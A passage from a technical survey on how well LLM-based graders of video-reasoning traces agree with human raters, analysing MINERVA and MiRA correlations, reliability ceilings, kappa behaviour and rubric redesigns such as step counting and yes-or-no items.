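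But the check compares two automatic graders with each other, so it can't show that either agrees with human raters. Both graders had the same prompt, examples and reference traces. If both gave full marks for completeness to any fluent trace, they would agree even when the trace was incomplete. The graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study shared errors in this way.

The check also covers only the models' averages. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated graders would rarely produce the same one by chance. But if the models clearly differ in quality, two graders could easily agree on the order even when they disagree about many individual traces.

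The twelve people in the human study for *Minerva-Ego* answered the questions but did not score any traces. There is therefore no human correlation for the new prompt or either of the newer graders, which could be better or worse than the ones from 2025.

Other researchers have also used MiRA to compare video systems. The multi-round search system from *Active Video Perception* scored higher overall than any of the alternatives, with gains on the temporal, logical and completeness criteria. The temporal gain is the most convincing of the three because MiRA agrees most closely with human raters on that criterion.

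### Results from mental health and medicine

Two text benchmarks report how closely an automatic grader agrees with human raters on each criterion. Neither covers timestamps or visual perception, but both have a criterion close to completeness.

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to grade reasoning about mental health in MIRAMIND. They compared its scores for 70 traces with those of two trained evaluators, who had discussed their disagreements and settled on a single score for each trace.

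*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to MiRA, graded answers to health questions rather than reasoning traces. The benchmark has 60 low-risk questions, each phrased in many ways in English and Chinese. It tests whether models leave out more information when the phrasing is less technical. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scored answers from 1 to 5. For completeness and actionability (whether an answer gives concrete next steps), it also had a checklist of what an answer to each question should contain. The researchers compared its scores with human scores for 230 answers.

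| Benchmark | Criterion | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAMIND | Logical coherence | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRAMIND | Informativeness | 0.857 | 0.665 |
| MIRAMIND | Terminology parsimony (no needless jargon) | 0.743 | 0.489 |
| MIRAMIND | Step adequacy | 0.686 | 0.593 |
| MIRA | Avoiding the question | 1.000 | Not reported |
| MIRA | Excessive disclaimers | 1.000 | Not reported |
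| MIRA | Completeness | 0.826 | 0.822 |
| MIRA | Oversimplification | 0.817 | 0.785 |
| MIRA | Actionability | 0.728 | 0.772 |

Exact agreement is a poor guide to which criteria the graders handle best. In MIRAMIND, it is much higher for informativeness than for step adequacy, but plain kappa is almost the same for both (0.481 and 0.479). Exact agreement and kappa together imply that the grader and the evaluators would have matched by chance on about 72% of the traces for informativeness and 40% for step adequacy. Most traces must have received the same informativeness score, which makes agreement easy.

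The two perfect results in MIRA are an extreme case. Almost no model avoided a question or added too many disclaimers, so nearly every answer got the best possible score. Xu and colleagues rightly leave out kappa for these criteria, because there was almost nothing to disagree about.

The perfect result for logical coherence in MIRAMIND is harder to interpret because MIRAMIND and MINERVA define logic differently. In MIRAMIND, a trace loses marks for logical coherence if its steps lack support in the input, whereas MINERVA's graders are supposed to ignore whether the model's perceptions were correct. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict MINERVA, where logic had the lowest correlation for most graders. It does show that a grader can match people on logic without a reference trace, at least under MIRAMIND's definition.

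But a perfect score is suspicious. On a larger set of 100 traces, the two evaluators gave the same score for logical coherence only 85% of the time before they discussed their differences. To match their final scores on all 70 traces, the grader would have had to choose the score the evaluators later agreed on in every borderline case. This is easier if nearly all the traces were coherent. A kappa of 1 requires at least two different scores in the data, but one trace scored differently from the rest would be enough.

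Xu and colleagues also checked whether their grader favoured GPT-5.4, a model it graded that came from its own family. They compared the grader's scores with human scores separately for each model family and found no sign that it did. Human scores are a better check than those of a second automatic grader, which could share the same bias.

Their completeness result is much stronger than MINERVA's. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which can't be higher than Pearson's r when the two sets of scores are positively correlated. Their grader's completeness scores must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.82 with people's scores, compared with 0.24 and 0.58 for Gemini 2.0 with a reference in the two MINERVA studies. The checklists may have helped, but the answers also differed a lot in quality. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.03 for completeness on a scale where higher is worse,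 while the other four models averaged between 2.27 and 2.40.

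## What can a low correlation on one criterion mean?

In MINERVA's May 2025 preprint, MiRA's scores for logic had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's scores. This may mean that MiRA can't grade logic, but a capable grader could also get a low correlation if the sample is too small, the human scores are unreliable, the traces are too alike, or people and the grader are judging different things. Each explanation needs a different test. The two versions of MINERVA provide some of the evidence, because the correlations were much higher in the October 2025 conference version, at 0.41 for logic and 0.58 for completeness (up from 0.24).

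### A small sample

To find the uncertainty in a correlation r, researchers usually convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n traces. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back to r, gives the 95% interval. The top of the preprint's interval for logic is 0.26, which is still a weak correlation, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the result.

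This calculation treats all traces as independent, but Nagrani and colleagues used two traces per question, and a confusing question can affect the scores of both. In the worst case, the second trace adds no information, and the effective sample sizes are 200 in the preprint and 100 in the conference version. The logic intervals then widen to 0.03–0.30 and 0.23–0.56, which overlap, but the completeness intervals, 0.10–0.37 and 0.43–0.70, still don't overlap.

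Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the correlations is larger than chance would usually produce. A direct test divides the difference between the two z values by its standard error. In the worst case, this gives p ≈ 0.03 for logic and p < 0.001 for completeness. The rise in completeness is therefore almost certainly real, and the rise in logic is probably real.

Nagrani and colleagues could get better intervals from the scores they already have. They would draw questions at random with replacement, keep both traces for each one, recalculate r, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the r values would give an interval that accounts for the fact that two traces share each question.

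### Unreliable human scores

Random errors in either set of scores lower the correlation between them. Suppose a human score H is the sum of T, the average score that many people would give the trace, and a random error E. The grader's score G is the sum of U, its own average over many runs, and a random error F. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they increase the variance of the scores but not their covariance. The reliability of the human scores is h = var(T) / var(H) and that of the grader's scores is g = var(U) / var(G), so

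r = corr(T, U) × √(h × g)

Since corr(T, U) can't be more than 1, r can't be more than √(h × g), the *reliability ceiling*. If h = 0.5 and g = 0.8, for example, even a grader whose average scores match people's perfectly can't get a correlation above 0.63.

For 0.17 to be the ceiling, h × g would have to be 0.029. If the grader were perfectly consistent, human reliability would be about 0.03, which means that 97% of the variation in people's logical scores would be noise. Real graders are less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), in which two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at 0.58, human reliability would have to be as low as 0.05 for the ceiling to be 0.17.

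Such low values are unusual, but some human ratings come close. In the Korean essay study, one reader's scores for natural phrasing had a reliability of 0.091, which limits a model's correlation with those scores to 0.30. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138, which gives a limit of about 0.37.

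A correlation also gives a minimum for human reliability, because h must be at least r². In the conference version, Nagrani and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.48 for logic (with GPT-4.1) and 0.59 for completeness (with Gemma-27B), so the human scores in that study had reliabilities of at least 0.23 and 0.35, apart from sampling error. If the preprint's human scores were only that reliable, their ceilings were 0.48 and 0.59, and MiRA reached about 35% and 41% of them. Unreliable human scores could therefore account for much of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. The preprint's human scores could have been even less reliable, since they came from a separate study with different traces.

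Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a way to estimate the ceiling for a perfect grader directly from individual ratings:

ceiling = √(1 − N / V)

V is the variance of the items' average scores. N is the noise in those averages, calculated by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by its number of ratings, then averaging the results over all items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. MINERVA has enough traces for this, but perhaps not enough raters.

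Cumlin also tested the method by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling should predict the correlation between the halves, and the two values were close. Both were 0.80 for one set of speech clips, and they differed most in another dataset, where they were 0.26 and 0.30.

An automatic measure of speech quality shows why the ceiling is useful. Across 2,500 clips, the measure's correlation with human ratings was 0.87, against a ceiling of 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. People rated those clips less reliably, but the correlation fell much further than the ceiling did, so the measure was probably also less accurate on them.

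### How well would another person do?

The ceiling is demanding, because a person rating the same traces would also make random errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) therefore adds a second limit, for a grader as reliable as one person. This limit is the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the reliability of the human scores used as the standard.

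*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) calculates both limits for recordings of people learning English. About 80 trained raters scored each recording for fluency. The reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the average of all the raters, so a perfect grader could reach a correlation of 0.99 but a typical person only about 0.60. Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82, higher than 81% of the individual raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) also compares language models with both a typical rater and the noise limit.

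If each MINERVA trace had only one rater, the limit on the correlation would be √h for a perfect grader and h for a second person. GPT-4.1's correlation for logic in the conference version was 0.48, which is about as good as a second person's if h was 0.5 but much worse if h was 0.8.

Researchers often judge a grader by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that items people disagree about can make a grader look better than it is. In one of their datasets, five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Claude 3 Sonnet answered the same questions. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

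| Items | People with one another | Claude with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four of the five agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Claude seems to match human performance on all the items together, but its apparent advantage comes from the items where people were divided. Where they were unanimous, it sometimes disagreed with all of them. In simulations, Elangovan and colleagues found that even random answers could seem better than people on divided items. When two people disagree, a random third answer may match one of them, and it can't agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

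He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the comparison is still unfair when the items are divided this way. The grader is compared with a majority or median answer, while people are compared with individual answers, which are noisier. Choosing items because people disagreed on them also automatically lowers human agreement.

To measure the second effect, He and colleagues replaced the model grader with a person. On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement on content was 0.43 higher than the human baseline for both Java and Python. When one of the human raters took its place, that rater's agreement was higher than the others' by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Across all items in three software benchmarks, the best graders from the original studies scored below a comparable human baseline on every criterion.

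A fair test for MINERVA would be to leave out one rater at a time and correlate that person's scores with the average of the others. Comparing this with MiRA's correlation with the same average would show whether MiRA does as well as a person. This requires at least three raters per trace.

### Traces that are too much alike

Correlation depends on differences between traces. If nearly all the traces are equally good, small scoring errors can change their order and the correlation will be low, a problem known as *range restriction*. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts and an automatic grader scored language models' responses to management problems. Their scores had rank correlations above 0.89 for the quality of the justification and for keeping to constraints. The correlation for actionability was not significant, which the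 paper attributes to near-perfect scores from both the experts and the grader.

A formula known as Thorndike's correction estimates what r would be if the scores varied more. It is named after Robert Thorndike, the son of the Edward Thorndike who documented the halo effect:

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the larger standard deviation of the human scores divided by the smaller one. The formula assumes that the grader's scores are linearly related to the human scores, and that the line's slope and the scatter around it stay the same as the range widens. The variance in the grader's scores that the line explains then grows by a factor of u², while the rest does not change.

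The spread of the human scores would have to be about 2.9 times as large for the completeness correlation to rise from 0.24 to 0.58. The average human score for completeness in the preprint was 0.725. If every score was 0, 0.5 or 1, the smallest standard deviation with that average is 0.249, when 55% of the scores are 0.5 and the rest are 1. The largest standard deviation on this scale is 0.5, when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. The spread can therefore at most about double. The limit is almost the same for logic, where the average was 0.770.

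| Criterion | Preprint r | Conference r | Increase in spread needed | r if the spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 0.33 |
| Completeness | 0.24 | 0.58 | 2.9 times | 0.44 |

A wider range therefore can't explain either change by itself. A doubling of the spread, combined with chance, could explain the change for logic, because 0.33 is inside the conference version's interval, but it would require very extreme scores. If the preprint's scores were averaged over several raters, their spread could have been smaller than 0.249, and the limit of two would not apply.

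The formula's assumptions are also doubtful here. On a three-point scale, a trace with the top score can't score any higher, so the scatter is unlikely to be the same across the scale. A more serious problem is that the conference study included different models. MiRA's average completeness scores on the full dataset were 0.68 to 0.82 for the three models in the preprint study. The conference study added VideoLLaMA3, whose average was 0.31. If people also gave its traces low scores, adding them would raise the correlation even if MiRA got no better at ranking any one model's traces.

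A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. Suppose the human and MiRA scores in the preprint both had a standard deviation of 0.3. Each variance was then 0.09, and a correlation of 0.24 gives a covariance of 0.24 × 0.09 = 0.0216. Full-dataset MiRA averages are available for four of the five models in the conference study. The variance between these averages is about 0.035, compared with 0.004 for the preprint's three models. If the average human scores differ between models as MiRA's do, the conference study's mix of models adds the difference, about 0.031, to the covariance and to both variances. The correlation becomes 0.053 / 0.121, or about 0.44. It would be about 0.49 if the original standard deviation were 0.25, and about 0.37 if it were 0.4.

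The new mix of models could therefore account for more than half of the rise in the completeness correlation. It probably had much less effect on the logic correlation, because MiRA's average logic scores for the same models range only from 0.72 to 0.83. To test this, Nagrani and colleagues could calculate the correlations separately for each model's traces. If the completeness correlations within models are still close to 0.24, MiRA was mostly distinguishing good models from bad ones.

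Researchers can also choose a sample with a wide range on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and automatic ratings for 300 samples of model behaviour drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the automatic scores. The paper warns that the wider range improves the agreement figures, which therefore apply only to that subset. A correlation from a sample like this helps show whether a grader can tell good traces from bad ones, but it overstates how well the grader will do on ordinary traces.

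### When nearly every trace passes

Very uneven scores also lower kappa, even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters mark 100 traces as pass or fail, agree on 92, and each pass the same share p. The agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)², which rises quickly as p approaches 1.

| Share that each rater passes | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
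| 50% | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 92% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

In the last row, each rater fails five traces, but they agree on only one of them. The low kappa is informative because it means the raters rarely agree about which traces are bad. It would be misleading only as a measure of how often they give the same score. Pearson's r equals kappa for pass-or-fail scores when both raters pass the same share of traces, so a correlation would be misleading in the same way.

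Elangovan and colleagues report an extreme case with 26 comparisons between two chatbots in which all the human raters agreed. Claude 3 Sonnet's choice matched theirs in 24 of the 26 (92%), but Fleiss's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled answers, was −0.04. Claude chose the same chatbot every time, and people chose it in all but two cases, so the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than 92%. Randolph's kappa, which treats the possible answers as equally likely, was 0.85 for the same data.

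The same thing can happen with two people. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two raters agreed on 70% of GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions, but their kappa was 0.00. This could happen, for example, if one rater passed every answer and the other passed 70% of them.

MINERVA's logical scores are much less uneven, since people marked down at least 23% of the preprint's traces. At a pass rate of 77%, two raters who agreed on 92% of traces would still have a kappa of about 0.77. Uneven scores may have lowered MiRA's correlation somewhat, but they can't explain why it is only 0.17.

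Uneven scores would be more of a problem for a test that used only the traces on which all raters agreed, since most of those traces could have full marks. He and colleagues had this problem with 85 descriptions of code changes. All six human raters had agreed on a score for how well each description explained the reason for the change. Even so, alpha between five automatic graders and these unanimous scores ranged from −0.33 to 0.30. He and colleagues attribute these low values to the uneven scores.

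### Different qualities under the same name

Two groups of people can each be consistent and still judge different things. Narayanan studied this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) using SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries of news articles. A group of three experts and a group of five crowdworkers had scored every summary on the same four criteria, with the same instructions. Narayanan had the language model Qwen2.5-32B score the summaries too and compared its scores with each group's.

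| Criterion | Model and experts | Model and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher would have concluded that the model was useless from the crowdworkers' scores alone, but fairly good from the experts' scores alone. Noise does not explain the difference, because the crowdworkers' average had a reliability of 0.82 or 0.83 on every criterion, which allows a correlation of up to about 0.91. The experts' averages had reliabilities from 0.71 to 0.96, though the experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more.

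Narayanan also measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary. The share was 18–34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the source article instead. The crowdworkers may have been reacting to the articles more than to the summaries, but Narayanan does not identify the cause or assume that the experts were right.

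The same check is reassuring for the conference version of MINERVA, because the human logical scores do differ between models. Nagrani and colleagues report that people's scores for Qwen2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA3 differed significantly, especially on time, logic and completeness, although the two models answered about the same number of questions correctly. The preprint gives only one human average per criterion, so readers can't run this check on it.

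People and MiRA could still have applied different standards for logic. A rater might take marks off for a conclusion that rests on a misread scoreboard, although the rubric requires raters to accept what the model perceived. To test for this, researchers could correlate each of MiRA's four scores with each of the four human scores. If MiRA's logical scores correlated more strongly with the human perceptual scores than with the human logical scores, people and MiRA were probably scoring different qualities as "logical".

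If the raters and MiRA applied different standards, that would explain a low correlation in both studies better than a rise from the first study to the second, because the rubric and MiRA's main prompt stayed the same. Different standards could still explain a rise if the second study had different raters who applied the rubric more as MiRA did, or traces on which the two ways of applying it rarely led to different scores.

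### More than one defensible score

Even people who interpret a criterion in the same way may find two scores reasonable and have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate this choice from real differences of opinion and from mistakes. They write the ratings that researchers observe as

O = F(Eθ)

θ is how often careful raters would accept each possible set of scores, such as "only 2" or "1 or 2". E adds the effect of mistakes, and F describes how raters pick a single score from the set they accept.

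Suppose 1 and 2 are both acceptable logical scores for 40% of the traces, by both human and MiRA's standards. If people give these traces a 2 and MiRA gives them a 1, the scores will differ on 40% of the traces without any disagreement about which scores are acceptable. The trace about aliens in a Scrabble video is a harder case, because a rater could defend either a 0 or a 2 for logic.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having five commercial language models rate whether texts were toxic. The usual methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by allowing for several valid answers. Their analysis assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and choose between acceptable scores in the same way. That is unlikely for MINERVA, since strict raters will tend to choose lower scores than lenient ones.

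To test this explanation, researchers could ask raters to mark every score they would accept, then count how often MiRA's score is among them. If it nearly always is, the low correlation comes mainly from the rubric's ambiguity. They would also need to do the same count for a grader that always gives 2, because raters who accept several scores on a three-point scale could often accept that one too.

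### A grader that can't do the task

Some graders are too weak to judge a criterion. If that causes a low correlation, stronger graders should do better on the same traces. Narayanan tested this with six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, though not at every step, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never went above 0.05. A stronger grader helped only where the human scores measured something the grader was also judging.

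In MINERVA's conference version, the two strongest graders, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, correlated better with the human scores on logic than the other graders did, so low correlations on logic are probably due partly to weak graders. On completeness, Gemma-27B did as well as those two, so the human scores, the wording of the criterion or the prompt they shared may be limiting all three.

Newer grader models do not always help. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the prompts from the original software studies. In nine comparisons with human scores, none of the three did better than the original best grader more than four times.

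A weak grader also can't easily explain why the correlations rose between the two versions of MINERVA, because MiRA probably used the same grading model in both. It could explain the rise only if the faults in the new traces were easier to spot. This is plausible for completeness, since VideoLLaMA3 seems to have written many very short traces, but less plausible for logic.

An easy way to separate several of these explanations is to read the traces on which people and the grader disagree. In the preprint, MiRA without a reference gave full marks for logic to at least 28 traces in which people found a fault. If most of the faults are wrong sums or conclusions that contradict the steps, MiRA missed real errors in logic. If most are errors of perception, such as misread scoreboards, people marked them under the wrong criterion. If careful readers can't agree on whether there is a fault, the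 definition of logic is too vague for any grader to follow.

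## Which changes to a criterion make raters and graders agree more?

Agreement usually rises when a criterion leaves raters less to decide. Researchers have tried counting steps, using a program to compare times, asking yes-or-no questions and writing clearer instructions. Averaging scores from more raters can also make the result more reliable, without changing the criterion. Most changes to the criterion reduce its validity somewhat, because a criterion that is easier to apply often covers less.

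### Counting steps

Under MINERVA's completeness criterion, a rater judges whether a trace skipped any steps. In *VCR-Bench*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a count instead. Their benchmark has 1,034 questions about 859 videos, each with a reference solution of about four steps. GPT-4o splits a model's trace into steps and compares them with the reference:

recall = reference steps that appear correctly in the trace / all reference steps

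precision = correct steps in the trace / (correct steps + incorrect steps)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall corresponds to completeness, and precision measures correctness. Steps that GPT-4o can't check against the reference count as irrelevant and are excluded from precision.

One question asks how many news anchors appear in a video. In the reference's three steps, a male anchor introduces a report about a fire, the next people to appear are reporters or interviewees, and a female anchor appears at about 2:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the correct answer, two, but it counted a man in a warehouse as the second anchor and missed the woman. If the grader accepts the model's first step, about the male anchor, and marks its other two wrong, recall, precision and F1 are all 1/3. If the model had written only its first step, recall would still be 1/3, but precision would be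 1 and F1 would rise to 0.5.

A model can raise its precision by leaving out steps it is unsure of. On perception steps, InternVideo2.5-8B had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 6.9%, while GPT-4o had 61.0% and 51.4%. Precision alone would make InternVideo2.5-8B look far better. F1 corrects this by combining precision with recall. InternVideo2.5-8B had an F1 of 12.9, and GPT-4o had 55.8.

Recall also removes one cause of disagreement, because the number of reference steps is the same however a rater divides the trace, while precision still depends on that division.

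GPT-4o still has to judge whether the trace contains each reference step, and it counts a step as found only if the trace gets its time, objects and logic right. This recall therefore measures more than completeness. A trace that included every step but got every time wrong would have a recall of 0. Under MINERVA, the same trace could lose marks for time but still get full marks for completeness.

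Qi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.89 between models' F1 scores and their answer accuracy as evidence that the method works, but this correlation doesn't show that people would match the steps as GPT-4o did.

Nagrani and colleagues used a simpler measure in *Minerva-Ego*, the share of relevant objects in the reference trace that the model's trace also mentions. Two people with the same list of objects should rarely disagree, except over synonyms such as "pan" and "skillet". But a trace could mention every object and be wrong about what happened to each one, so this measure works better as a check on completeness scores than as a replacement for them.

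A stricter count also requires the steps to be in order. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems with pictures. To check its automatic scores, three experts scored models' solutions to 20 of the problems by hand. They gave each solution a score of m/N, where m is the largest number such that the solution covered the first m of the N reference steps in order. If the reference has seven steps, a solution that misses only the third gets 2/7, the same as one that stops after the second.

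This rule makes sense for a derivation in which each step depends on the one before, but less so for a video question, where a solver can often gather the evidence in any order. The paper describes "moderate variation" between the three experts even with such a precise rule. An expert still has to decide whether a solution that compresses two steps into one has covered both.

### Comparing times and places by program

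*Where Have I Been?* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a program to compare the model's response with the reference. Its benchmark, Retrace, has 8,458 questions about videos filmed by someone walking through indoor spaces, such as how many times the camera returns to where it started. The model lists the video frames for each visit in a fixed format, and the program extracts and compares the frame numbers.

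A program like this gives the same trace the same score every time, but its rules can still be wrong. Li and colleagues had an annotator check 40 traces that had passed and 40 that had failed. The program had read 78 of the 80 correctly, but the annotator accepted only 66 of its verdicts. Of the 14 wrong verdicts, 13 were failures that should have been passes. For example, on questions about which place the camera reached first, the program required the right frame for every place, although only the earliest one mattered.

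After the researchers loosened three rules, the verdicts matched the annotator's on 76 of the same 80 traces and on 73 of 80 new ones. The second figure is a fairer measure of agreement because the researchers had used the first 80 traces to revise the rules.

Loosening the rules also changed the benchmark's findings. On questions about return visits, the share of correct answers with wrong visits in the trace fell from 40% to 11%. On questions about order, the share of correct answers with a faulty trace fell from 75% to 0%. The new order rule agrees better with the annotator, but it checks only the place that the trace names as first or last. That place is also the answer, so a correct answer always passes, even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

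Building the reference takes most of the effort. Two annotators reviewed all 153 walkthroughs to decide which frames show the same place. In 82.7% of the walkthroughs they agreed on every decision to merge places, and they discussed the rest. People still make the difficult judgements, but only once, before grading begins. The fixed format seems less of an obstacle. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write out routes in a set form, the program could read all 374 replies.

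### Yes-or-no items

Researchers can also replace a broad criterion with several yes-or-no items written for the question. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, compared its correct and flawed solutions, and wrote up to eight items covering steps a solution should include, mistakes to avoid and optional strengths.

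To test the automatic grader that applies these items, two of the researchers judged 664 of them across 100 solutions. The grader agreed with the human verdicts on 89.3% of the items (Cohen's kappa 0.76). When the grader and the researchers both named the step an item referred to, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

These figures compare a grader with people, so they don't show how well two people would agree. The mix of items may also inflate the kappa. Solutions with correct answers satisfied only 12.5% of the items about optional strengths, and the other solutions satisfied none, so a grader that always answered no would usually be right about those items. A kappa for each type of item would show how much of the agreement comes from reading the solutions.

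Graders can still disagree a lot on yes-or-no items. *Autorubric* compares two automatic graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 items for research reports written by three AI systems. The items are weighted by importance, and the graders agreed least on the minor ones.

| Importance of the item | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nice to have | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| Supporting point | 80.9% | 0.566 |
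| Core finding | 80.8% | 0.532 |

Dropping the minor items would therefore help, but only a little. Agreement also depends on the subject of the item. The graders disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts involving critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. In three quarters of all disagreements, Gemini answered yes and Claude answered no, so limiting the choices to yes and no does not remove differences in strictness between graders.

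Graders and human markers can disagree often on items for partial credit. In another test in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash graded students' chemistry answers that teaching assistants had already marked. For one question, it matched the human verdict on 96.9% of answers for an item about core charge, but on only 15.6% for an item about partly explaining ionization energy. The rubric also had an item for a full explanation, and the teaching assistants probably ticked one or the other. The grader judged each item in a separate request, so it may have given credit for a partial explanation to every answer with a full one.

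In *Autorubric*, the grader matched the reference label on a set of chatbot conversations 87% of the time for the one yes-or-no criterion and 38–58% of the time for four criteria with ordered levels. This doesn't show that checklists produce more agreement than rating scales because, as the paper acknowledges, the criteria also measured different qualities. The yes-or-no criterion was factual accuracy, while the others included naturalness and helpfulness. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to score the same quality of the same traces with both a checklist and a rating scale.

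The health study by Xu and colleagues shows no clear advantage for checklists either. Weighted kappa for oversimplification, which had no checklist, fell between the values for the two criteria that had one.

Having fewer options can also raise exact agreement automatically. The two raters in the earlier example gave six traces 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If a 1 or a 2 becomes "yes", the first rater says yes to all six and the second to the last three. Exact agreement rises from 0 to 50%, but kappa only rises from −0.33 to 0, which is chance level. The raters originally ranked the traces identically, but the new answers no longer show this because the first rater's are all the same.

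### Splitting the temporal criterion

MINERVA's temporal question covers both whether a trace gives times and whether they are right. Two items could replace it:

1. **Presence:** Does the trace give a time for each piece of information from the video? Times copied from the question do not count.
2. **Accuracy:** Is each of those times within two seconds of the matching time range in the reference trace? If the trace gives no times, the answer is "not applicable".

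The table shows how four traces from earlier sections score under both versions. For the original version, the first two scores come from the examples in MiRA's prompt, and the other two are scores the wording seems to allow.

| Trace | Original score | Presence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey passes, with no times | 0 | No | Not applicable |
| Hearts on a building, with 00:37 copied from the question | 2 | No | Not applicable |
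| Passing cars, with the speech at 07:15 instead of 00:05 | 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| Electrical connector, found at 05:13 instead of 05:12 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Under the original criterion, the hockey and car traces could both get 0. With two items, the hockey trace fails the presence item and the car trace fails the accuracy item.

For traces with many claims, researchers could use proportions. Suppose a trace takes six facts from the video and gives times for three of them, two of which are right. Its presence score is 3/6 and its accuracy score is 2/3. Their product, 2/6, is the share of all the facts that have a correct time. It can serve as a single temporal score, and a trace without times still gets 0.

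Counting "not applicable" as 0 when averaging the accuracy scores would bring back the original confusion. Leaving it out would favour models that give a time only when they are sure, much as precision favours InternVideo2.5. Researchers should report both averages and the number of traces the accuracy figure is based on.

The choice of a two-second limit also matters, because almost a third of GPT-4o's times on Know-Show's timing questions would pass with a six-second limit but fail with a two-second one. Stating a limit stops raters from using different ones, but it doesn't show which limit is right. Nagrani and colleagues could test the new items on the 200 traces from the conference version by having at least two people score each trace under both wordings.

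### Clearer instructions and rater training

MINERVA's middle score means that a trace "partially" fulfils a criterion, but the rubric doesn't describe what that looks like. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fill such gaps using scores that people have already given. A reasoning model scored each text 16 times and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human score. A language model then turned the common patterns in these attempts into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each score. The reasoning is a guess at what the human raters thought, since another line of thought could lead to the same score.

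Four language models then used the old and new instructions to rate stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. With the better of two sets of new instructions, the models' average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361 on Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of texts two raters put in the same order. Agreement among the four models, measured by the intraclass correlation, rose from 0.580 to 0.621.

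These gains are modest, and they may be smaller for difficult texts, because Zhang and colleagues removed texts with widely varying human scores from three of the five datasets. They also did not test whether the new instructions help people agree with one another.

For one criterion, how engaging a story is, the models agreed less with each other under the new instructions (0.810, down from 0.883) but more with people (0.380, up from 0.303). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old wording had given all the models the same bias. If so, the models had sometimes agreed on wrong scores, and the drop in their agreement was an improvement.

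The new instructions may also have changed what one criterion means. The original complexity scale covers how elaborate and deep a story is. Under the new version, raters also consider whether the story's elements are connected and coherent. A story can be complex and incoherent, but the human raters may have given incoherent stories low marks for complexity anyway. If so, instructions derived from their scores would make this halo effect part of the criterion.

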